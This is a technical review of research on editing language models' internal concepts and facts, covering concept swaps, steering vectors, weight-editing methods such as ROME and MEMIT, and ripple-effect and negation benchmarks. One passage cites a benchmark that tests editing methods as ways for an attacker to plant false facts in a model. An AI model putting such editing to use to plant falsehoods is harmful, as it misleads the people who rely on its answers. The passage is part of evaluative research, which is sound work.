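Changing the question can reveal that an edit only links a name to an answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced an internal "France" with "China" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". If the model uses one variable for the country, the same edit should change every answer to the one for China. An edit that linked France to Beijing would produce China's answer only for the capital, and an edit that only made the word "China" more likely would produce it for neither prompt.

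The researchers did not build the edit from these questions. Over 1,000 ordinary texts, they calculated the average effect of a small change in a hidden state on what the model is likely to output, then or later. This gives a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary, and they call the method the Jacobian lens. If $V$ is a matrix whose columns are the directions for "France" and "China", the swap is

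$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the amounts of the two directions in the hidden state $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges those two amounts. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token, over a band of middle layers.

The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. The full test had 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 cases (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was already weak, so there was little to swap. The model may calculate with small numbers differently, or it may store them along directions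 that do not match the number words.

The swap can also target a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" depends on the unstated concept "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8".

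Other tasks did not respond to the edit. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it answered questions about the passage. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This could be because they made the swap only in the question, so the model could still read the language from the passage. A similar test on line lengths avoided that problem by making the swap at every token. The model's answer about how long a line was changed from 46 characters to 65, but it still broke its own lines in the same place. Number words were almost absent from the lens during the line-breaking task, so the model probably did that task in another way. An edit can therefore change a model's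 answers to questions about a concept without changing all of its related behaviour.

The original swap was much weaker in open models. *iLens* repeated the test on five of them, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, using several questions per concept and editing one layer at a time. It scored each edit by how far the edit moved the new answer into the model's ten most likely tokens and the old answer out of them, averaged over layers, with 100 as a perfect score. The original swap scored 1.3 to 4.1, and the replacement method in *iLens* scored 3.4 to 31.4. These are not success rates, so they are not comparable with the 40% in Claude. The replacement method calculates a new edit for every prompt, using the rest of that prompt, so its higher scores are weaker evidence that a single edit works on questions it was not built from.

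Each of the lens's directions also belongs to a single token, which limits what a reading can show. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a reading of "photo" could come from "photoperiodism" or another word that starts the same way. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, therefore used a set of tokens for each concept when they extended the test to models that also process images. Their swaps redirected answers to multi-step reasoning questions, and larger sets generally had stronger effects.

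### Side effects on third concepts

A swap from France to China should not change the model's output about Brazil. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured this type of side effect for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Their method estimates a linear map from the hidden state of an item, such as Osaka, to a later hidden state for the category above it, Japan. Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan". To move Osaka to India, they subtract the direction for Japan and add the one for India. They also held out whole branches of the hierarchy, fitting maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on places in Asia and Africa.

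An edit succeeds if the new category becomes more probable than the old one. The side effect is measured by applying the same edit to an item, such as Beijing, from a third category and counting how often the model gets a question wrong that it previously got right. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| How the directions were found | Success | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from item to category | 0.56 | 0.21 |
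| Linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average hidden state of the items in a category | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The linear map clearly beats the classifier, succeeding far more often with almost the same side effect. It produces a stronger edit than averaging, but these figures do not show a more selective one, because the side effect is about three eighths of the success rate for both methods. The measure of success is also lenient. In a related test, the new category ranked first among all the options in only 31% of cases after the edit, compared with 1% before it.

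When Sakata and colleagues used one domain's map in another domain, it often still identified an item's category, but its edits succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The same gap appeared between models. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right category 74% of the time, but its edits succeeded only 35% of the time. A direction that still detects a concept in a new domain may therefore be useless for changing it there.

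They also edited only the lowest level of the hierarchy and asked about the higher ones. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, its continent should become Europe, but if the edit moves it to China, its continent should still be Asia. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, answers that should have stayed the same did so 85% of the time. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%, so the continent must often have changed when the country did not. The direction for France probably contains something about Europe as well, and the model does not seem to be working out the continent from the new country.

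### Predicting failures and finding reversed vectors

Testing every steering vector in every setting takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for signs of reliability in the data used to build the vectors. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired hidden states pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive examples from negative ones more cleanly. These signs can't establish that the vector represents the concept, because a cue shared by every pair would also make the differences point in similar directions. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so similar performance does not mean that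 two prompt types have produced the same vector.

Tan and colleagues also found that a vector tended to transfer better between two settings when the model behaved more similarly in them without steering. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient, since people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

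Even a vector that separates examples very well may not push the model in the expected direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built vectors for individual attention heads in three models and found some that detected a trait but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked wealth-seeking answers above others 97% of the time, but the more of it they added, the less wealth-seeking the model's answers became. Tan and colleagues had seen vectors have the reverse effect on some inputs, but the vectors Torop and colleagues found had it on average. They found examples for all five traits they studied in all three models. They picked the three strongest for each trait in each model, so their sample does not show how common such vectors are.

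They could usually identify a reversed vector without generating any text. The check is to steer one head and observe the later heads that also detect the trait. If $a$ is the output of a later head, $\mu$ is that head's own vector for the trait, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, they calculate

$$\kappa(\alpha) = \frac{\text{average of } (a_{\text{steered}} - a_{\text{unsteered}})\cdot\mu}{\text{standard deviation of } a_{\text{unsteered}}\cdot\mu}$$

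over a set of questions. A normal vector makes the later heads respond as if the trait were more present, so $\kappa$ rises with $\alpha$. With a reversed vector it falls. The average slope over the later heads classified 82% of 90 vectors correctly. Torop and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic and do not claim that it explains the reversal. One possible explanation is that some heads become active when a trait is present in order to dampen it.

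Torop and colleagues then applied the check to inference-time intervention, a method that steers the heads that best detect a trait, on the assumption that they all push the same way. Flipping the vectors with a negative slope improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments on free-text answers, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. They built the free-text vectors from free-text answers and the multiple-choice vectors from answer letters, so anyone who moves a vector from one format to the other should check its sign again.

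## Following an edited fact into the facts it implies

Steering vectors have to carry over to new formats and questions, and an edited fact also has to carry over to the facts it implies. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower is also in Italy, and a visitor needs a different train ticket to see it. A model that has only learned to answer "Rome" will get questions about these other facts wrong. Researchers call these implied changes the edit's ripple effect, and they have built benchmarks to measure it since 2023. The way weight edits work already suggests where they will fail.

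### Rewriting one entry in a layer

The most common methods are called locate-then-edit. They choose one or more MLP layers and treat each layer's output matrix $W$ as a store that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$, so that $Wk = v$. In the example that Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, use, the fact to change is that Google developed the browser Chrome. The key identifies Chrome and the value carries the information that Google developed it. To replace Google with Apple, a researcher takes three steps:

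1. Run the model on "Chrome" after several different openings and average the activity of the MLP's neurons at the last token of the name. This gives the key $k^*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the model complete "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple". Penalties keep the change small and discourage it from altering how the model completes "Chrome is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k^*$ now returns $v^*$.

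ROME takes the third step with a rank-one update, which adds the product of one column and one row to the matrix. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, write it as

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the layer's output changes by

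$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k' = (v^* - Wk^*)\;\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it.

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the words after a subject cannot affect the key at its last token. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore produce the same key and receive the same change, and later layers must apply that change only to the location. If a question never names the tower, the edit has an effect only if the model produces a similar key at that layer some other way.

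MEMIT finds keys and values for many facts, then calculates a single change per layer that fits them all as closely as possible. AlphaEdit adds the constraint that the change must have no effect on a large set of keys for facts the researchers want to keep.

### What the usual scores leave out

Standard scoring tests an edit on the edit prompt (efficacy), its paraphrases (paraphrase score) and neighbouring subjects (specificity). Each score only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, so it can miss a lot of damage. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit. Specificity was 72.7% by the usual comparison but 31.0% when the model had to produce the right answer itself, even though the test included only facts that the model could produce before the edits.

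Even with stricter scoring, none of the three scores covers facts that follow from the edit. A model can get full marks on all three and still place the Eiffel Tower in France.

### Six tests around one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to fill this gap. The paper illustrates the benchmark's six kinds of test with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

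| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession is now a right answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
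| Preservation | Which sibling of Prince is not Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four tests belong on the must-change list and the last two on the must-stay list. In Compositionality I, the edited fact comes first, and the model has to continue from it to a fact about Carminowe that it learned before the edit. In Compositionality II, the edited fact comes second, so the model has to identify Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records before using it.

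The last row depends on whose mother changes. If siblings share a mother, either Carminowe now has Prince's mother or Prince now has Carminowe's. RippleEdits keeps Prince's mother the same. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem for fathers in *ChainEdit* and point out that both updates are logically valid. The two updates correspond to different stories about who adopted whom. A model that changes Prince's mother fails the RippleEdits test without being inconsistent.

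### The 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that RippleEdits has 5,000 edits, but the subsets they describe add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent real changes, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, built from the knowledge base Wikidata. The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a separate network to turn gradients into small edits. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the first LLaMA, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters.

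Aliases were easy, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting, but the weight-editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across all six tests. The table shows the four hardest tests for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
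| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

No method was best at everything, so a single average would hide which implied facts an edit updates. Scores also depended on how popular the subject was. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them.

The best results came from leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3, which the researchers could edit only in this way, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three subsets. These models could therefore often draw the right conclusions when the prompt stated the new fact. This doesn't show that the prompt changed a stored concept, because the model could read Carminowe's name from the text instead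 of retrieving it.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and method. For LLaMA edited with ROME, 20.5% of these were the old answer, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and 34.5% were other wrong answers or unrelated text. So in most failures, the edit had disturbed the model's information about the subject without replacing it with something consistent, rather than simply leaving the old fact in place.

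### Whether the edit took in the first place

A failed ripple question is informative only if the model gives the new answer to the direct question. Cohen and colleagues therefore scored only edits that had worked. For GPT-2 XL, that left an average of 722 of the 1,000 edits to popular subjects. They also kept only questions for which the model could correctly state the linking facts. For example, before asking about someone's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new parent's children.

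Without this filter, an edit that does nothing can look like one that fails to spread. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several editing methods as ways for an attacker to plant false facts. Knowledge Neurons, one of these methods, had almost no effect on Llama 3 8B. The score for giving the planted answer was 22% before the edit and 21% afterwards, and the score on related questions stayed at about 21% to 22%. The model kept 96% of the unrelated facts, compared with 42% after ROME edits, but ROME raised the direct score to 99% and the related score to 58%. The weak spread of the Knowledge Neurons edits is not evidence about ripple effects, because there was no new fact to spread.

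Earlier edits can cause the same problem. When Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, MEMIT's efficacy fell to 0.0%, while AlphaEdit's was 96.5%. When they made the same number in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy was 76.2%. A ripple test on the MEMIT model edited one fact at a time would therefore test a broken model.

Filtering out failed edits hides how often a method fails, so a method that succeeds on only a few easy edits could still score very well. The best solution is to report the share of edits that succeeded, the ripple score for those edits, and the ripple score for all requested edits.

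### Implied facts that are no longer unseen

Newer methods have made direct edits more reliable but have not solved the ripple problem. Dong and colleagues tested MEMIT, a variant of it and two kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The edits succeeded about 99% to 100% of the time, but logical generalisation was only 16.5% to 23.7%.

Some of those failures may have come from missing knowledge. Suppose an edit changes which university someone attended, and the test asks for the city where that person studied. If the model places the university in a different city from Wikidata, its answer can be marked wrong even if its reasoning is correct. Dong and colleagues propose three versions of the benchmark to address this. One drops questions that need facts the model lacks, another rewrites them to fit the facts the model has learned, and the third puts the linking fact in the prompt.

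ChainEdit uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change, then edits those too. Combined with MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, it raised logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. This helps anyone who wants a consistent model, but the higher score no longer measures whether changing one fact changed a concept. If the researchers edit in both the new president and the new First Lady, a question about the First Lady directly tests an edit.

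The same thing can happen less visibly in a comparison between methods. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored ten methods on all 839 edits they requested from the popular subset. MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama 3 8B was 58.3%, about three times the 18.6% that Dong and colleagues found. But Huang, Liu and colleagues gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one, and Dong and colleagues' score for MEMIT with the extra edits was almost the same, at 58.7%. So the extra facts probably explain the higher score, rather than any progress in how a single edit spreads.

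### The same edit from two directions

Park and colleagues ran RippleEdits on 100 edits to popular subjects. SUIT, their own method, tries to limit the key to features that distinguish one subject from another, and to limit the change in value to two directions. The scores are the share of answers that were correct.

| Test | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
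| Compositionality I | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical generalisation | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| Preservation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Relation specificity | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

MEMIT's scores are hard to interpret. Alias questions ask for the edited fact under another name. MEMIT did well on them in 2023, when Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits. Its alias score of 0.131 in this table suggests that many of the MEMIT edits here failed.

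AlphaEdit answered every alias question correctly, about half of the questions that continue from the new fact, and none of the questions that reach the edited subject through another subject. The update formula predicts this pattern. "Prince" and apparently "Prince Roger Nelson" produce keys that trigger the edit, but "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not. The zero may be based on very few questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) had only 25 to 40 usable questions of this kind for 273 popular edits, because the models had to know the linking facts. At that rate, 100 edits would yield about 9 to 15 questions.

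The same pattern appears in a larger test using MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues whose questions chain several facts together. The version that Mao and colleagues use has 3,000 cases with false facts, of which 1,135 need two steps and the rest need more, and 1,868 cases based on real changes over time. In Shi's tests on two-step questions, models edited with AlphaEdit answered 30% to 58% correctly when only the first fact had been edited, but 6% to 12% when only the second had been.

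Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. On RippleEdits, Shi's fine-tuned models answered 76% to 80% of Compositionality II questions correctly but only 26% to 30% of Compositionality I questions. In Compositionality II, the right answer is the new answer that fine-tuning trained the model to output. In Compositionality I, it is something else the model already knew, such as the new sibling's profession. Compositionality I is therefore the better test of a fine-tuned fact, because a model that has only learned to output the new answer can pass Compositionality II, but on Compositionality I it gives the sibling's name instead of a profession.

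### Editing the same fact in several layers

To study why ROME edits fail on two-step questions, He et al. made the same edit at different depths of GPT-J. One of their MQuAKE examples is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" Before the edit, the model has to get from the tallest building to the Burj Khalifa, and from there to the United Arab Emirates. The correct answer becomes France if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, or Spain if it moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The researchers edited the first fact in 240 cases and the second in 359. Their prompts encouraged the model to answer immediately, without writing out the steps.

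They identified three kinds of failure:

- **Hopping too late.** The model works out the first step in earlier layers than the second. If researchers put the Burj Khalifa's new location in an early layer, the model may not yet have identified the building when it passes that layer.
- **Weaker generalisation in later layers.** The subject's key depends more on the wording of the prompt in later layers. The average cosine similarity between the keys for an original prompt and a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. A less similar key retrieves less of the new value.
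- **Overfitting to the edited answer.** After an edit to the first fact, the model often stopped at that fact and answered "Eiffel Tower" when it should have named a country. With the edit in layer 5, ignoring that answer and taking the model's next choice raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121. In the unedited model, the same correction raised it only from 121 to 125.

The first two problems call for edits in different layers. A fact that comes second in a question has to be in a later layer, but an edit there often fails when the wording changes. He and colleagues therefore copied the same edit into several layers. The table gives accuracy on two-step questions and specificity on a separate set of 100 edits.

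| Layers edited | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5 and 15 | 27.1% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 58.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

Editing two layers barely helped, but editing six nearly doubled the average. He et al. attribute this to more routes by which the model can reach the fact and to better generalisation to new wordings.

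A less favourable explanation is that the model had a stronger general tendency to give the edited answer, such as "Spain", without any improvement in reasoning. This would account for all of the results. The gain came entirely from questions whose answer is the edited answer, while accuracy on questions whose answer is a different fact fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. Specificity also dropped sharply, so the model was giving the new answer in many places where it was wrong. Both explanations may be partly right, and questions to which "Spain" is the wrong answer would help separate them.

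### When the model cannot combine facts it already knows

A model can fail a two-step question even when the edit worked, because models often cannot combine two facts that they can each output correctly on their own. This is the main confound in ripple tests, and checking that the model can output each linking fact does not remove it.

Shi measured this problem on 213 MQuAKE questions. Each question starts from an edited fact and then requires a second fact that the model should already have learned. For example, an edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship. Shi tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Before editing, the models recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts, and after fine-tuning they recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. But they answered only 30%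 of the two-step questions correctly.

The control is to ask each unedited model the same questions and score it on the original facts. The three models answered only 51% to 54% correctly, even though they had learned those facts in ordinary training.

Comparing the two runs question by question shows which failures count against the edit. For every 100 questions, Qwen 2.5 answered about 54 correctly before the edit. After fine-tuning, it still answered about 20 of those (37%) correctly, plus another 10 it had missed before. In about 34 of the 70 remaining questions, the model could combine the original facts but not the new ones, which is evidence against the edit. It had also failed the other 36 before the edit, so they are weak evidence about the edit's effect.

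This control isn't perfect, because the edited question depends on a different final fact. The model may correctly give the official language of Lipnitskaya's original country but not that of Latvia. A tester should also ask directly what the official language of Latvia is.

Shi then used a more precise control, inserting the new intermediate answer directly into the model. Shi ran the unedited model on "This is about Latvia", saved a hidden state at "Latvia", and inserted it into the two-step question at the end of the phrase describing the country. If the model then answers correctly, it can carry out the second step, and the edit had failed to supply what that step needs. If it still fails, the problem lies in the second step or in the insertion. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 on sentence-completion questions.

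| Model | State inserted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, scored on the original facts | None | 51% |
| Edited by fine-tuning or a related method | None | 21% to 28% |
| Edited by fine-tuning or a related method | The new intermediate answer | 54% to 55% |
| Edited by fine-tuning or a related method | The old answer or an unrelated one | At most 20% |
| Unedited | The new intermediate answer | 68% |

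Inserting the right state roughly doubled the accuracy of the edited models, so much of their failure came from the edit. Inserting an unrelated state gave a low score, so the insertion doesn't help just by disturbing the model. But even with the right state, the edited model still missed 45% of the questions, and those failures are not good evidence that the edit was superficial.

The hidden states support the same conclusion. In layer 24 of Qwen 2.5, the state at the end of the description was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before editing and in only about 37% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answered "Latvia" when asked directly, but when a question required the country for another step, the hidden state usually still resembled the old one. CaKE, a method that adds practice questions requiring reasoning with the new facts, did not help on these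 questions. When asked about the skater's language, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia" and the CaKE model answered "Russian".

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to fine-tuning that penalises the distance between the two states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's state in layer $t$ at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state for Latvia. Another term keeps the states for a few other subjects unchanged. LEGIBLE's training data contained no two-step questions, but the three edited models answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the 213 questions correctly, more than the models did with their original facts.

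Comparing LEGIBLE with the inserted state also helps check whether it relies on a path that the model doesn't normally use. On the sentence-completion questions, LEGIBLE scored 63%, 56% and 58%, no higher than the 68%, 57% and 58% that the unedited models scored with the whole correct state inserted. It did about as well on the roughly three quarters of questions that contained none of the descriptions from its training. But it also changed facts it should have left alone. In Qwen 2.5, 66% of facts about other subjects with the same relation survived, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98% after AlphaEdit.

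On Shi's 213 questions, AlphaEdit scored 46% to 53%, close to the 51% to 54% that the unedited models scored in the control, using their own facts. Its score of 0.482 on Compositionality I may therefore be due as much to the models' difficulty with two-step questions as to the edit. That difficulty doesn't explain its near-zero scores when the second fact is edited, because LEGIBLE answered 73% to 94% of those questions correctly in the same models.

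All of these figures are for models that have to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the new fact first and then use it as text, which makes the task much more like having the fact in the prompt. Ye and colleagues' edited chat models had that advantage when they did well on multi-step questions in ordinary conversation. Testing with written reasoning shows whether users will get consistent answers, but testing without it gives better evidence of whether the edit reached the internal variable.

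### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that researchers should edit a fact where the model retrieves it. Researchers find that place with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure that Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL. If the assumption were right, a successful edit would also be evidence of where the model stores the fact.

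*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether edits succeed where tracing locates a fact. According to He et al.'s summary, the locations that tracing identified did not correlate with where edits succeeded, and layer depth made little difference to ROME's efficacy. He et al. report similar results for GPT-J, with efficacy of 100% in layers 5 and 10, 97% in layer 15 and 94% in layer 20. An edit can therefore work at almost any layer in this range, so its success does not show that the layer stored the original fact.

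The depth of the edit matters much more for implied facts. When the edit was moved from layer 5 to layer 20, accuracy on two-step questions that begin with the edited fact fell from 28.3% to 3.3%, but efficacy fell by only six points. A researcher who chose a layer by efficacy alone would have almost no reason to prefer layer 5 to layer 20.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found a closer match between tracing and editing in models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing pointed to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token, as in ordinary language models. But the best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing without matching them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edits directly.

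Edits made at the right location could still fail on unseen states. They worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers grew longer. To produce "Inter Miami", for instance, the model passes through a state where one word is filled in and the other is still masked, but the researchers had fitted the edit only on states with both words masked. Fitting it on the partly filled states as well recovered much of the lost performance.

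## Asking questions to which the edited answer is wrong

A model that has only learned to output "Rome" after the words "Eiffel Tower" can get full marks on the standard tests, because "Rome" is the right answer to the edit prompt and its paraphrases, and the usual specificity prompts never mention the tower. Catching this model requires prompts that mention the tower but to which "Rome" is the wrong answer, and the simplest way to write one is to add the word "not".

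### Nine editing methods and the word "not"

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues ran this test on nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,000 facts from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They wrote a positive and a negated version of every edit and every query, which gives four combinations of edit and query. Their example edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Every sentence in the example begins "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux", and the table shows how each one continues.

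| Edit | Query | "English" is |
|---|---|---|
| "... is English" | "... is" | Right |
| "... is English" | "... is not" | Wrong |
| "... is not English" | "... is not" | Right |
| "... is not English" | "... is" | Wrong |

They then counted how often the model's output exactly matched the target, here "English". These are the results for MEMIT.

| Model and dataset | Positive edit, positive query | Positive edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, positive query |
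|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% |
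| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 43.0% | 43.9% |

On Multi-CounterFact, the edited Llama gave the target on 98.2% of positive queries after a positive edit, and it still gave the target on 69.4% of the negated ones. The summary score for a row is the average of the two matched combinations minus the average of the two mismatched ones:

$$\frac{98.2+97.8}{2}-\frac{69.4+81.5}{2}\approx 22.6$$

A model that ignored "not" would score 0 on this dataset, and one that never gave the target answer when that answer was wrong would score 98. The best of the nine methods scored 26.1. Liu, Xu and colleagues infer that the edits probably rely on shortcuts instead of meaning, and write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets.

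### What an unedited model does with "not"

Supporting that inference also requires knowing how each model completed the negated queries before editing, which they did not measure.

A negated sentence has no single right completion. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" could continue with "German", "Thai" or "known". Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore count only the edit's target, "English", as an error, which is reasonable. But "English" was a true completion before the edit, and a likely one, since English is such a common language. If the unedited model already chose it 30% of the time, those cases would count as failures even if the edit had no effect on negated sentences. Such failures would mean that the edit had spread too little, whereas under the shortcut explanation the edit created too strong a link.

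Unedited language models also handle negation badly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight of them questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate. Dividing MEMIT's 69.4% by its 98.2% shows that the edited Llama 3 also repeated its answer about 71% of the time.

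The exact match is a coincidence, because the prompts and the versions of Llama differ, but the ranges also overlap. On two sets of factual questions, the unedited Llama 3.1 repeated its answer 57% and 87% of the time. The edited Llama 3 did so 62% of the time on MQuAKE and 91% on ZsRE. On three of the four datasets, adding "not" seems to affect an edited fact roughly as it affects a fact from ordinary training, so much of the apparent collapse could come from the model rather than the edit.

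Yoon and colleagues also studied how four of these models process negation internally. They found that the models mostly suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. Suppression fails more often when the model assigns the original answer a higher probability. An edit that makes its target very probable could therefore fail on negated queries even if the model stored the new fact like any other. If the target is the model's default alternative, the model may give it on negated queries even without the edit.

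With Llama, the nine methods gave the target on only 4% to 8% of negated Wiki-CounterFact queries, compared with 65% to 78% of positive ones, which does not fit a uniform collapse. The table by Liu, Xu and colleagues shows that error rates on negated queries are by far the lowest on this dataset, although they write that its error rates are usually higher than those on the others. On a more lenient measure, which counts how often the target is more probable than the old answer, the rates are 76% to 81%, so the model usually still ranked the target above the old answer but output something else. The lenient measure needs a baseline even more than the strict one does, because an unedited model that understood "not" would also rank the old answer low.

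The strongest evidence for a shortcut comes from combining a negated edit with a positive query. After edits such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", Llama completed queries such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with the target, here "English", in 81.5% of Multi-CounterFact cases. The query contains no negation, so misreading "not" in the query cannot explain the result. The unedited model also had little reason to give the target, since the dataset's targets are false. On Wiki-CounterFact, the rate for Llama was still 34% to 56%.

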